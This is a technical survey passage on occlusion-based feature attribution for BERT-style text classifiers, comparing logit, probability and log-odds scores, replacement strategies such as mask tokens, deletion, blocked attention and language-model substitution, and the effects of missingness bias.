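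Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proposes a fifth option for image heatmaps, which adds the logit and the log-probability together. It comes from a theorem about how the two kinds of heatmap relate. If E_k is the heatmap for the logit of class k, the heatmap for the probability of class c is

p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k).

Apart from the factor p_c, this has the same form as the first-order formula for ΔL. The subtraction removes regions that support a competing class just as much. In a picture of a cat and a boxer, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability heatmap did not. But when p_c is almost 1, all the other p_k are almost 0 and the probability heatmap fades away. This happened with a picture of an axolotl that the network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Adding the logit fixed this. For masking, however, the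 combined score would be Δz_c + ΔL, so a fall of 2 in all the logits would still score 2. The log-odds avoid both the fading and the sensitivity to shared shifts in the logits.

The axolotl example also shows why it is better to compute log-odds from logits than from probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability in that example rounds to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. People who can see only probabilities have to cap them. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) does this in an audit of models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. It keeps probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to about ±9.2. In that audit, caps from 0.00001 to 0.001 left the ranking of words unchanged.

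A "confidence" value from a model server is a worse substitute. Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, computed this value from the entropy of the class probabilities in one version and from the top probability in a later one. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the first method gives 0.632 and the second gives 0.844, so a software update would change word scores based on this value. The later version's value is also always based on the top class, so if masking a word changes the prediction, the values before and after masking are for different classes.

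### The other meaning of "logit difference"

Researchers who study the internal circuits of language models use "logit difference" to mean the margin between two tokens' logits in one run on one input. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The logit-difference score in occlusion is instead the difference between one class's logits in two runs.

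*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same kind of task and reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the two names. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. The paper then replaces some of the network's internal activations with those from another prompt, a technique called activation patching, and measures how much of the difference disappears. The effect of such an intervention is the change in the logit difference, Δz_Mary − Δz_John.

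The two meanings are easy to confuse when reading advice on metrics. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares several metrics and gives the logit difference the most weight when they disagree. This is a good reason to use the margin, which equals the difference between two log-probabilities and so is unaffected by shifts shared by both logits. It doesn't support using the raw logit of a single class.

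The choice between logit difference and probability also affects activation patching results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts and found stronger effects at the last token of the subject when measuring probability than when measuring logit difference. It also warns that probability can overlook components that work against the correct answer. A probability already close to zero can't fall much further, but the logit difference can.

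### Classifiers with one output and with two

A classifier with two classes can have either one logit or two, and the logit-difference score behaves differently in each case.

When the model has a single logit s, it computes the probability of the positive class with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so s is the log-odds of that class. Softmax logits can all shift by the same constant without changing the probabilities, but any change to s changes p. The logit difference is therefore already a difference in log-odds. If the model predicts the negative class, the relevant log-odds are −s, and the score is s(x\S) − s(x). The same applies to filters that can give a message several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat", with a separate sigmoid for each. The probabilities of these labels don't have to sum to 1, so each label has its own score and its own loss.

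With two logits and a softmax, the probability of the predicted class depends only on the margin between the logits, which equals the log-odds. For "superb", the margin falls by 4.80, from 4.50 to −0.30, but the logit-difference score is 1.90. The score equals half the fall in margin, 2.40, minus the 0.50 rise in the average of the two logits.

A two-logit head without a shared shift therefore gives scores half as large as a single-logit head that produces identical probabilities. Someone comparing the two classifiers could easily conclude that the two-logit model is less sensitive to its input. Scoring the two-logit head by its fall in margin removes the discrepancy. Cross-entropy for the predicted class is the same for both heads, so loss changes need no correction.

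### The label and the number of texts

Changing the class used to compute the loss can reverse the sign of a score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for explanation methods that remove features, sorts them partly by whether they explain a prediction, the loss for the correct label, the loss measured against the model's own output on the full input, or the loss over a whole dataset.

If a two-class model is wrong, the loss for the correct class and the loss for the predicted class always move in opposite directions, because the two probabilities sum to 1. With three classes, they can move in the same direction or in opposite directions. Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0 but the second class is correct. Masking a word that lowers the first logit to 1 raises the loss for the predicted class by 0.69 and reduces the loss for the correct class by 1.31. The word supported the model's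 prediction and so contributed to its error. If masking raises the third logit to 2 instead, both losses rise by 0.24.

The predicted class is the natural choice for explaining a decision. Cai argues this with the example of an image network that mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The heatmap for the predicted class highlighted the shark's tail, a clue to why the network confused the two. Cai adds that using the correct label instead makes judgements about an explanation depend partly on the model's accuracy, and that in practice people often have only the prediction.

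Averaged over a dataset, the rise in loss for the correct label shows how much the model's performance depends on a feature, such as a document's title. This average can be close to zero even if the feature strongly affects individual predictions, because the feature may help on half of the texts and mislead the model on the other half.

Saturation matters a lot in such averages. Suppose a model predicts 100 texts correctly, and masking the title lowers the predicted class's logit by 2 in each text and leaves the other logits unchanged. If 99 of the predictions have a probability of 0.999 before masking and one has 0.5, that one text accounts for 69% of the total rise in loss. All 100 texts contribute equally to the mean logit difference, which is 2. The average rise in loss correctly measures the effect on performance, but it reflects little of how the model treats titles in the other 99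 texts.

### Experiments that compared the scores

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared occlusion using logits with occlusion using probabilities. They used a recurrent network that sorted film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment with only 46.3% accuracy. They scored each word by replacing its vector with zeros and recording the change in the correct class's logit or probability. They then deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences in order of their scores and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and the probability version of occlusion scores 100.

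For sentences the network had classified correctly, Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words first. The logit version reached 96, practically the same as 100 given standard deviations of up to 16. For sentences the network had got wrong, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first to see whether the prediction would become correct. Here the logit version reached only 50, which they attribute to the logit not being normalised by the scores of the other classes.

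The formulas fit this explanation. To correct a mistake, the correct class's logit has to exceed that of the class the network wrongly preferred. Deleting a word that supports only the wrong class does this by lowering the wrong class's logit and leaving the correct class's logit unchanged. The word then has a logit-difference score of zero for the correct class, but a clearly negative probability score.

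The test somewhat favours probability because it measures accuracy, which depends on how the classes compare, but people who explain classifiers usually care about that comparison. The test used a recurrent network and zeroed the words, so the size of the gap may be different for a BERT-style model with mask tokens. Arras and colleagues also found that explanations of individual texts were more helpful when they used the predicted class instead of the correct one.

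Newer comparisons mostly use methods other than occlusion. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Nguyen explained the same generated tokens three times, using the logit, the log-probability and the probability. Over 120 questions, the rank correlation between the prompt-token rankings was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

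The last figure would be 1 for leave-one-out occlusion. Log-probability and probability give different results in Integrated Gradients because the method weights the gradients by a probability that changes along the path, whereas occlusion compares only the original and masked inputs. The logit can still disagree with the other two scores in occlusion, as the three-class examples show.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to give a chosen label whenever a planted pattern appeared, so they knew which pixels a good explanation should highlight. Methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. They left out occlusion, partly because of the computation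 it requires. Their results suggest that a preference for logits or probabilities in one family of methods may not carry over to another.

Delaunay's audit comes closest to the masked-classifier setting. It covers seven models, one of them built on ModernBERT, and deletes words by default. Its main comparison is between KernelSHAP applied to probabilities and KernelSHAP applied to log-odds, using the same model runs for both. KernelSHAP estimates each word's contribution from up to 512 copies of the text with different words removed.

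Delaunay expected the log-odds to help where the models were very confident. Removing one of two redundant cues might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. On natural text, the log-odds did not consistently help. In tests with planted rules and saturated probabilities, they were better at detecting pairs of words where either one was enough to trigger the decision, and worse at detecting pairs where both were necessary. Delaunay had also expected the log-odds to do worse on less confident inputs. When most of a text is missing, the probability of the original class can be close to zero, and the extreme log-odds of those versions then strongly influence the estimates. Leave-one-out scores are less affected, since only one word is missing at a time, but masking a long span could cause the same problem.

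## What to put in place of the removed text

Mask tokens are one possible replacement for the removed words. Each replacement leaves some trace of the missing text and adds something the classifier may respond to. The table shows both effects for "charmless" in "the script is charmless but the acting is superb", again assuming that the word splits into two pieces.

| Replacement | What the encoder receives | What remains of the word | What is new |
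|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | Two [MASK] tokens | Place and length of the gap | A token that fine-tuning never used |
| Blocked attention | The full text, but no other token can draw on "charmless" | Place and length, as a jump in position numbers | Very little, since the other words share the freed attention |
| Deletion | "the script is but the acting is superb" | Nothing directly | Broken grammar and new positions for later words |
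| [UNK] | Two symbols for unreadable text | Place and length | A hint that the text contained something odd |
| [PAD] | Two filler symbols | Place and length | Filler in the middle of a sentence |
| Zero vector | Two positions without a word vector | Place and length | A vector that belongs to no word |
| Words from a language model | Several complete sentences, such as "the script is weak but the acting is superb" | Place, grammatical role and sometimes the word itself | Whatever evidence the new words carry |

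If a word is split into two pieces and each is replaced with a mask token, the input still shows that two pieces are missing, which suggests an uncommon word. BERT was also pretrained to predict masked tokens, so the vector at a masked position may encode a prediction of the missing word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced blocked attention as an alternative. The original token stays in the input, but every attention head sets its weight to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one. This has the same effect as setting the token's attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which is how GPT hides later words. A classifier that uses the [CLS] vector then receives nothing from the hidden word. The other words keep their position vectors, so the only trace of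 "charmless" is the gap between "is" at position 4 and "but" at position 7. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do something similar for images. They drop one image patch at a time from an encoder that treats patches as tokens, so they don't have to choose a grey or blurred filler.

Deletion leaves only real words, but the remaining text may be ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It 's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the prediction, so almost every word gets a large score. In a negative review, deletions hardly change the probability, so almost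 every word scores close to zero. Using logits instead of probabilities wouldn't fix this. If broken grammar still raises the logit of "negative", most words in the negative review get negative scores, as if they were evidence against the prediction.

Deletion is more attractive for whole sentences, because a review with one sentence missing is usually still grammatical. However, the later words move to new positions.

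[UNK] is slightly different from a neutral blank because it can occur in real data. If it mostly stood for angry emoji in the fine-tuning data, the classifier may have learned to associate it with negative sentiment. In RoBERTa and other encoders that can split any text down to bytes, the unknown token practically never appears in training, so its effect is close to arbitrary.

[PAD] fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length, and BERT normally blocks attention to it. The model was therefore not trained on inputs in which other words can attend to [PAD]. Some papers, including *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), call this replacement "zero" because [PAD] is token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary. The label is easy to confuse with setting the word's vector to zero.

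Replacing a token's vector with zeros doesn't fully remove its influence either. BERT adds the position and segment vectors to the zero vector and normalises the sum, so the layers above receive a vector of ordinary size that matches no word. That vector also still takes a share of attention from the real words. Shrinking a vector only part of the way to zero hides even less. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to scale each token's vector by a number between 0 and 1, hiding as much of the input as possible while keeping a DNA classifier accurate. With the scaled inputs, the classifier was 98.4% accurate at telling four broad groups of organisms apart. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to 76.4%, so the partly shrunk tokens had probably still been contributing a lot.

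### Which replacements cost the least accuracy

Hase and colleagues compared blocking attention to the removed tokens, replacing them with mask tokens, deleting them, replacing them with zero vectors, and replacing them with words from a language model. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with ten random seeds each on SST-2 and on SNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, choosing the same tokens for every method, and measured how far accuracy fell.

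Blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of these two methods beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points with BERT and 5.5 with RoBERTa. On SST-2, it did so by up to 2.4 points with BERT and 4.7 with RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens with BERT on SST-2, and replacement words from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. These classifiers were trained only on complete texts. When Hase and colleagues also trained BERT on texts with words removed, the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

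The most natural-looking replacement did worst, probably mostly because the language model has to invent so many words, and the classifier responds to them as it would to any others. If a 20-word review loses 80% of its words, for example, the language model has to write 16 words from the remaining four. Hase and colleagues sampled only ten substitutes per text, but that doesn't seem to be the cause, since 25 to 100 samples did slightly worse in their tuning tests.

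Hase and colleagues call accuracy a proxy for how unfamiliar the altered texts are to the model. It is a reasonable proxy, but a replacement can score well on it without being a good choice for occlusion, for three reasons.

- Some loss of accuracy is correct. A classifier that has lost 80% of a review should do worse, and nobody knows how much worse. A smaller loss could mean that the replacement is less disturbing, or that it gives away more about the removed words.
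- Accuracy only changes when a prediction flips. Suppose every mask token lowers the logit of "positive" by 0.5, whatever word it hides. In the review of the charmless script, that logit would fall from 2.40 to 1.90 and the prediction would stay the same. But every word in a positive review would get an extra 0.5 in its logit-difference score, while words in negative reviews would get nothing extra.
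- Removing a fifth or more of the tokens is much more drastic than leave-one-out. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured the effect of a single token on BERT classifiers. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on a task with passages of about 300 tokens. Replacing it with a word from BERT lowered accuracy by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points.

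For a single word, these two replacements differ little in accuracy, although they can give individual words very different scores. Hase and colleagues' ranking is more relevant to long spans, but the evidence is still indirect because they removed scattered tokens, not continuous spans.

On balance, mask tokens and blocked attention look like the sensible defaults for BERT and RoBERTa. Running both takes little compute, and if a word's score changes a lot between them, that is a good reason not to rely on that score.

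### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues rejected both mask tokens and [PAD]. In their example, a classifier labelled "It's also, clearly, great fun." positive with probability 0.979, and replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowered the probability to 0.890. In log-odds, this drop credits the comma with 2.5 bits of evidence for a positive review, which is hard to believe. They suspected that the classifier was reacting to the strange input.

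Their alternative, input marginalization, uses a language model to propose words for the gap and averages the classifier's predictions over them. The average is

p(c | x\i) = Σ_w q(w | x\i) · p(c | x with w at position i),

where q(w | x\i) is the probability that the language model gives to word w at position i. The score for the original word is the weight of evidence from 2008, the fall in log-odds in bits, with BERT now supplying the probabilities of the missing values. To score a token, the procedure first puts [MASK] in its place and runs the pretrained BERT to get q. The mask token therefore goes only to the language model and never to the classifier. The procedure then runs the classifier once for each proposed word.

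For example, suppose BERT proposes three words for the last position of "the script is charmless but the acting is superb". The numbers are invented.

| Word | Probability from BERT | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| terrible | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.989 |

The weighted average is 0.68, so the log-odds fall from 6.5 bits to 1.1 and "superb" scores 5.4 bits. With the mask token, the log-odds fell by 4.80 in natural-log units, or 6.9 bits. Averaging the three sentences' log-odds instead of their probabilities would give 4.8 bits.

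A full average would need one classifier run for each of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary items. Kim and colleagues kept only words with a probability above 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per token and gave nearly the same scores (correlation 0.9999). That is still about 15,800 runs for a 20-token sentence, against 21 for leave-one-out. A cutoff of 0.001 leaves 33 words per token, with a correlation of 0.993. Spans need far more runs, because two tokens with 791 candidates each have about 626,000 possible pairs.

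The scores looked more sensible in some ways. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral averaged 0.053, compared with 0.175 when Kim and colleagues used [PAD]. They had left mask tokens out of the comparison because [MASK] never appears during classifier training, so it would "obviously" cause the same problem. Hase and colleagues' later results suggest this was too hasty, as mask tokens were among the least disruptive replacements they tested.

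The scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on word prediction in film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier was the same, but BERT had become better at predicting these words in a review.

Harbecke and Alt developed the same idea independently. They sample 100 substitutes per word from BERT and use the fall in probability instead of log-odds, so scores range from −1 to 1. For RoBERTa classifiers, the average correlation between these scores and deletion scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment, and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is expected, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what that classifier detects.

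In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labelled "forced , familiar and thoroughly condescending ." as negative. Among the methods they compared, only language-model substitution gave "forced" a high score. Some of BERT's substitutes, such as "familiar" and "old", kept the prediction negative, but others, such as "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", made it strongly positive. When "forced" was deleted, the rest of the sentence was enough for a negative label. Substitution compares "forced" with words that could have been there, so the high score reflects how strongly the classifier responds to praise in that position at least as much as what "forced" contributed.

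### Words that the context gives away

Pham and colleagues object that input marginalization assigns almost no importance to any word that BERT can guess. In their example, "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" is paired with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The correct label is "contradiction", and a person would point to the balloons. But when one of the words "hot", "air" or "balloons" is missing, BERT restores it with a probability of 0.9997, 0.988 or 0.963, respectively. Most of the average therefore comes from the original sentence, and the scores for all three words are near zero. The scores stayed near zero all three times that Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights.

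For the original word, the two predictions are the same, so only the other candidates can lower the probability. Their total weight is 1 − q, where q is BERT's probability for the original word, so the fall can't exceed 1 − q. For "hot", the limit is 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on the word.

BERT's top guess was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on sentence pairs and 65% on long passages. It gave these correct guesses an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. When the word was one that people had marked as important, BERT guessed it less often on film reviews (41%) and sentence pairs (43%), but more often on long passages (69%).

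Pham and colleagues conclude that a typical correct guess limits the score to 0.19. That limit applies to the fall in probability, which Harbecke and Alt use, but not to Kim and colleagues' log-odds. If a classifier's probability is 0.999 and every other candidate would bring it to zero, a word with q = 0.81 could score up to 7.9 bits, "air" up to 3.7 and "hot" up to 0.4. So log-odds weaken the objection when the classifier is very confident, but they don't remove it, because the other candidates are usually similar words, such as "compressed" for "hot", and few of them change the prediction much.

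Pham and colleagues reject the fix of leaving the original word out of the average because the other candidates for a word like "hot" have almost no probability. Using them would bring back the implausible sentences the method is meant to avoid.

A reasonable reply is that the two methods measure different things. The masked logit difference estimates what happens to the output when a word is unavailable, while input marginalization estimates how much the word changes the output expected from the rest of the text. Harbecke and Alt describe their scores as the value of the information a word adds. Zintgraf and colleagues, who used the same approach on images, saw the near-zero scores as a benefit because they considered predictable pixels redundant. To score highly, a pixel had to be relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. "Hot" adds hardly any information to "air balloons",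 so by this standard a score near zero is correct.

The reply works as long as people know which question they're asking. Suppose a toxicity filter blocks messages that contain "Black Lives Matter" because it reacts to "Black". If BERT can restore "Black" from the other two words, input marginalization will give it a score near zero, and someone checking the filter for bias will miss a problem that masking the word would reveal. The reply also holds only if the classifier has learned the same associations between words as the language model, and it may not have. A classifier can rely on "hot" without using the fact that "air balloons" predicts it.

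Scoring the whole phrase "hot air balloons" avoids much of the difficulty, because BERT is less likely to guess all three words at once. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the method beats plain deletion for single words, but they suggest it might be more useful for phrases. Their tests used a shortened version with only BERT's ten most likely words. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of the full method, so the two are similar but not interchangeable.

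### Encoders that were never shown a mask

Mask tokens are a sensible default for BERT because its pretraining used them, but not every encoder was pretrained on them. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks together. A small generator fills in masked tokens, as BERT does, and the main network, the discriminator, receives the filled-in text and decides whether each token is original or a replacement. People fine-tune only the discriminator, which never receives a mask token during pretraining.

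The software gives no warning when a model receives [MASK] without having processed it in pretraining, because the token is still in the vocabulary and has a vector. ELECTRA's generator and discriminator share one table of token vectors, so the generator's training shaped the vector for [MASK], but the discriminator's layers never had to process it. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) uses the same pretraining task, but the discriminator's vector for each token is the generator's vector plus a correction, which starts at zero and changes only through the discriminator's own loss. Since [MASK] doesn't occur in the discriminator's input, its correction should stay at zero. A DeBERTaV3 classifier that receives [MASK] is therefore using a vector fitted to the generator. The original DeBERTa was pretrained with masked language modelling, so it doesn't have this problem.

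Hase and colleagues didn't test these encoders, so it is unclear how badly mask tokens work in them. Blocked attention seems the safer choice, since it doesn't introduce a new token. The discriminator was pretrained on text containing words from a language model, but its task was to detect them, so a fine-tuned classifier might still react to a word that looks like a replacement. Blocked attention is also closer to XLNet's pretraining, which hides words by masking attention to them. The match isn't exact, as Clark and colleagues point out, because XLNet uses two streams of attention in pretraining and only one in fine-tuning.

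ModernBERT's pretraining does use mask tokens, but three of its other design choices affect the alternatives:

- Its rotary embeddings encode the distance between tokens. Deletion therefore changes only the distances between words on opposite sides of the gap, so it is probably less disruptive than in BERT. Deleting a long span also brings distant text into the 128-token window that most layers use, while a long run of masks fills that window with masks.
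- Its software strips out padding before the embedding layer. If it treats a [PAD] or a blocked position as padding, the result is a deletion, and it is worth checking whether the later words keep their old positions.
- It normalises each token's vector right after the embedding layer, without first adding a position vector. Multiplying a word's vector by 0.25 before this step has almost no effect, because normalising restores its size. Fading a word out gradually, as Berman and colleagues do, would therefore not work at that point in ModernBERT.

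Mean pooling causes problems with almost every replacement, because the average that the classifier uses includes the final vector at the hidden position. If a mask token replaces the word, that vector may contain the encoder's prediction of the missing word. If attention to the word is blocked instead, the vector still contains the original word, since blocking only stops other tokens from attending to it.

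Berman and colleagues expected their mean-pooled DNA classifier to give roughly equal probabilities for all classes when the whole sequence was masked, since nothing was left to classify. It did so only after they applied the mask twice, first to the initial token vectors and again to the transformer's output before averaging. Classifiers that use the [CLS] vector didn't need the second step. The equivalent for a mean-pooled text classifier is to block attention to the hidden positions and also leave them out of the average.

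## Whether the change comes from missing information or from an unfamiliar input

Masking "superb" removes the word from a classifier's input and adds a token that the classifier never received during fine-tuning. Mask tokens and blocked attention disturb BERT less than most other replacements, but they still produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model trained on.

The logit-difference score combines both effects. Let z* be the logits of an imaginary classifier that gives the same results on complete texts but has also learned to deal with missing words. Then

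Δz_c = [z_c(x) − z*_c(x\S)] + [z*_c(x\S) − z_c(x\S)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information, and the second is the effect of the unfamiliar input. The score of 1.90 for "superb" could be 1.50 from the first and 0.40 from the second, or 0.50 and 1.40. Running the classifier can't separate the two effects because it gives only z, not z*.

### A classifier of single words

Hase and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to argue that the unfamiliar input is a problem:

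1. Someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, with a sentiment dictionary as the training data.
2. They explain a prediction by replacing the word with [MASK]. The input has no other words, so the masked input is the same whichever word it was.
3. The score of every word is therefore the classifier's output for that word minus one fixed number, f([MASK]).
4. The dictionary has no entry for [MASK], so the classifier can't learn the right output for it from the data. The number depends mostly on the pretrained weights, the random starting values and training settings such as the learning rate.
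5. Every explanation therefore includes a quantity that the data did not determine.

The table gives invented numbers for three versions of this classifier, fine-tuned with different random seeds. All three give "superb" a logit of 2.4 for "positive" and "passable" a logit of 0.4. They differ only in their logit for [MASK].

| Seed | Logit of "positive" for [MASK] | Score of "superb" | Score of "passable" |
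|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

"Superb" scores 2.0 higher than "passable" with every seed, so their ranking doesn't change. But "passable" counts in favour of "positive" with the first seed and against it with the third, even though the classifiers agree on both words.

Whole sentences are a less extreme case. In a 20-word review, the other 19 words still influence the output, and the encoder learned something about [MASK] in pretraining. The example shows that accidents of training can affect the scores, but not how large the effect usually is.

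### What people expect a score to mean

Hase and colleagues credit the most concrete earlier argument to Sara Hooker and co-authors, who pointed out that when accuracy falls on altered inputs, we can't tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues think this argument fails for a single trained model, because the replacement was the only difference between the two runs and so caused the change in the output. A model familiar with masks might have responded differently, but it would be a different model, and z* in the equation above belongs to that hypothetical model.

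Their own objection is about what people take "importance" to mean. They borrow a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who call an explanation socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to treat a word as evidence, not to depend on a random seed.

This seems right, so the answer depends on what someone wants to know. If an engineer wants to know how a network responds to [MASK], the raw score is correct by definition. But someone whose message a toxicity filter blocked wants to know what the filter would have done without a certain word. No one sends messages containing [MASK], so the filter's response to it matters only as a stand-in for the missing word. If the word is deleted instead, the shortened message is one the person could have sent, and if the filter reacts badly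 to its broken grammar, that is how the filter would really have behaved.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that an unfamiliar input can push predictions in a consistent direction, which they called missingness bias. This does more harm than random noise, which would average out over many texts. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. An image classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but it switched to "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible.

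Jain and colleagues removed small square patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the patches' tokens for a vision transformer. When half of each image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first, so lost information was probably not the main cause. The transformer's predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes and often didn't change when large parts of the image were missing.

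The bias affected explanations too. LIME removes random parts of an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the lists of most important patches for different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would.

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

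bias = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k).

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of complete and masked inputs that the model assigns to class k. The bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the class frequencies on masked inputs from those on complete inputs, and it is zero when they are equal. Jain and colleagues reported the entropy of the predicted classes instead. If the model predicts all K classes equally often on complete inputs, the bias equals log K minus that entropy, so each measure determines the other.

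Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 500 of 1,000 complete reviews positive and 500 negative. If masking changes the split to 400 positive and 600 negative, the bias is 0.02. If masking changes the split to 200 and 800, the bias is 0.19.

The measure has two weaknesses:

- **It can miss errors.** If masking flips 150 positive reviews to negative and 150 negative reviews to positive, the totals stay the same and the bias is zero, although 30% of the predictions changed. A shift in the logits that flips no prediction doesn't register either.
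- **It can penalise sensible behaviour.** Suppose 60% of the complete reviews are positive. When every word is hidden, the best guess is always "positive", so an ideal classifier would get a bias of log(1/0.6), or 0.51.

A large value at light masking is therefore a much clearer warning than the same value when most of the text is missing.

### What a constant pull does to the scores

In the simplest form of missingness bias, masks move the logit of one class by the same amount in every text. The table starts with the scores from the earlier example, "the script is charmless but the acting is superb", which are assumed to contain no bias, and adds this shift whenever the input contains a mask.

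| Masked word | No pull | Masks lower "positive" by 1.0 | Masks raise "positive" by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.90 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| is (the first one) | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.55 |
| charmless | −0.90 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

Every score in a column moves by the same amount, so the signed ranking and the gaps between words stay the same, but the signs and sizes change. In the third column, "charmless" appears to support a positive verdict, and "is" seems to matter more than half as much as "superb" did without the pull.

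Rankings by absolute value also change. Without a pull, the order is "superb", "charmless", "is". With the first pull, "is" ranks above "charmless", and with the second, "charmless" ranks first.

The pull also distorts comparisons between positive and negative reviews. Log-odds don't remove it, because it affects one class more than the other. If masks lower the "positive" logit by 1.0 and raise the "negative" logit by 1.0, the log-odds change by 2.0, twice as much as either logit.

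In a long text, the median score gives a rough estimate of how much masking itself changes the output, since most words, like "is", probably have little effect of their own. The estimate is poor for a short review in which half the words express an opinion.

The shift caused by masking itself may also vary from text to text. If so, subtracting one number won't remove it. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports that most masking methods can't remove the patterns a network has learned without triggering new ones. It proposes learning the replacement values that remove the most patterns.

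### One word or many

Pham and colleagues found little reason to worry about unfamiliar inputs when only one word is deleted. The table compares the small accuracy losses from deleting one token with the losses on LIME's altered texts, which lack about half of their tokens.

| Task | Accuracy on full texts | Points lost, one token deleted | Points lost, about half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 87.83 | 3.52 | 16.38 |
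| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 90.92 | 4.92 | 25.74 |
| MultiRC (questions about passages) | 69.10 | 1.10 | 17.85 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out doesn't need realistic replacements, because its altered texts hardly hurt the classifier's performance. When they had BERT fill the gaps in LIME's texts, LIME improved slightly in tests that retrain the classifier, but its scores didn't agree more closely with human annotations.

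Their finding makes it unlikely that deleting one word usually disrupts a BERT classifier severely. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because an effect too small to change predictions could still shift them without lowering accuracy. The experiment also deleted words instead of replacing them with [MASK], so it doesn't measure the response to [MASK].

Part of the loss in the last column comes from the missing words. *LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes the loss to unnatural text, as when "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad". It uses a language model to write fluent variants instead, which avoids broken sentences but, like any word substitution, can add new evidence.

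The problem grows with the length of the span because the altered text becomes less like the fine-tuning texts and because the masks' own effect on the logit may grow with their number. If each mask token lowers the predicted logit by 0.4, four filler words with no influence score 1.6 together. One word with a real effect of 1.0 scores 1.4, so the filler ranks higher. Even the signed ranking then fails, unless it compares only spans with the same number of masks.

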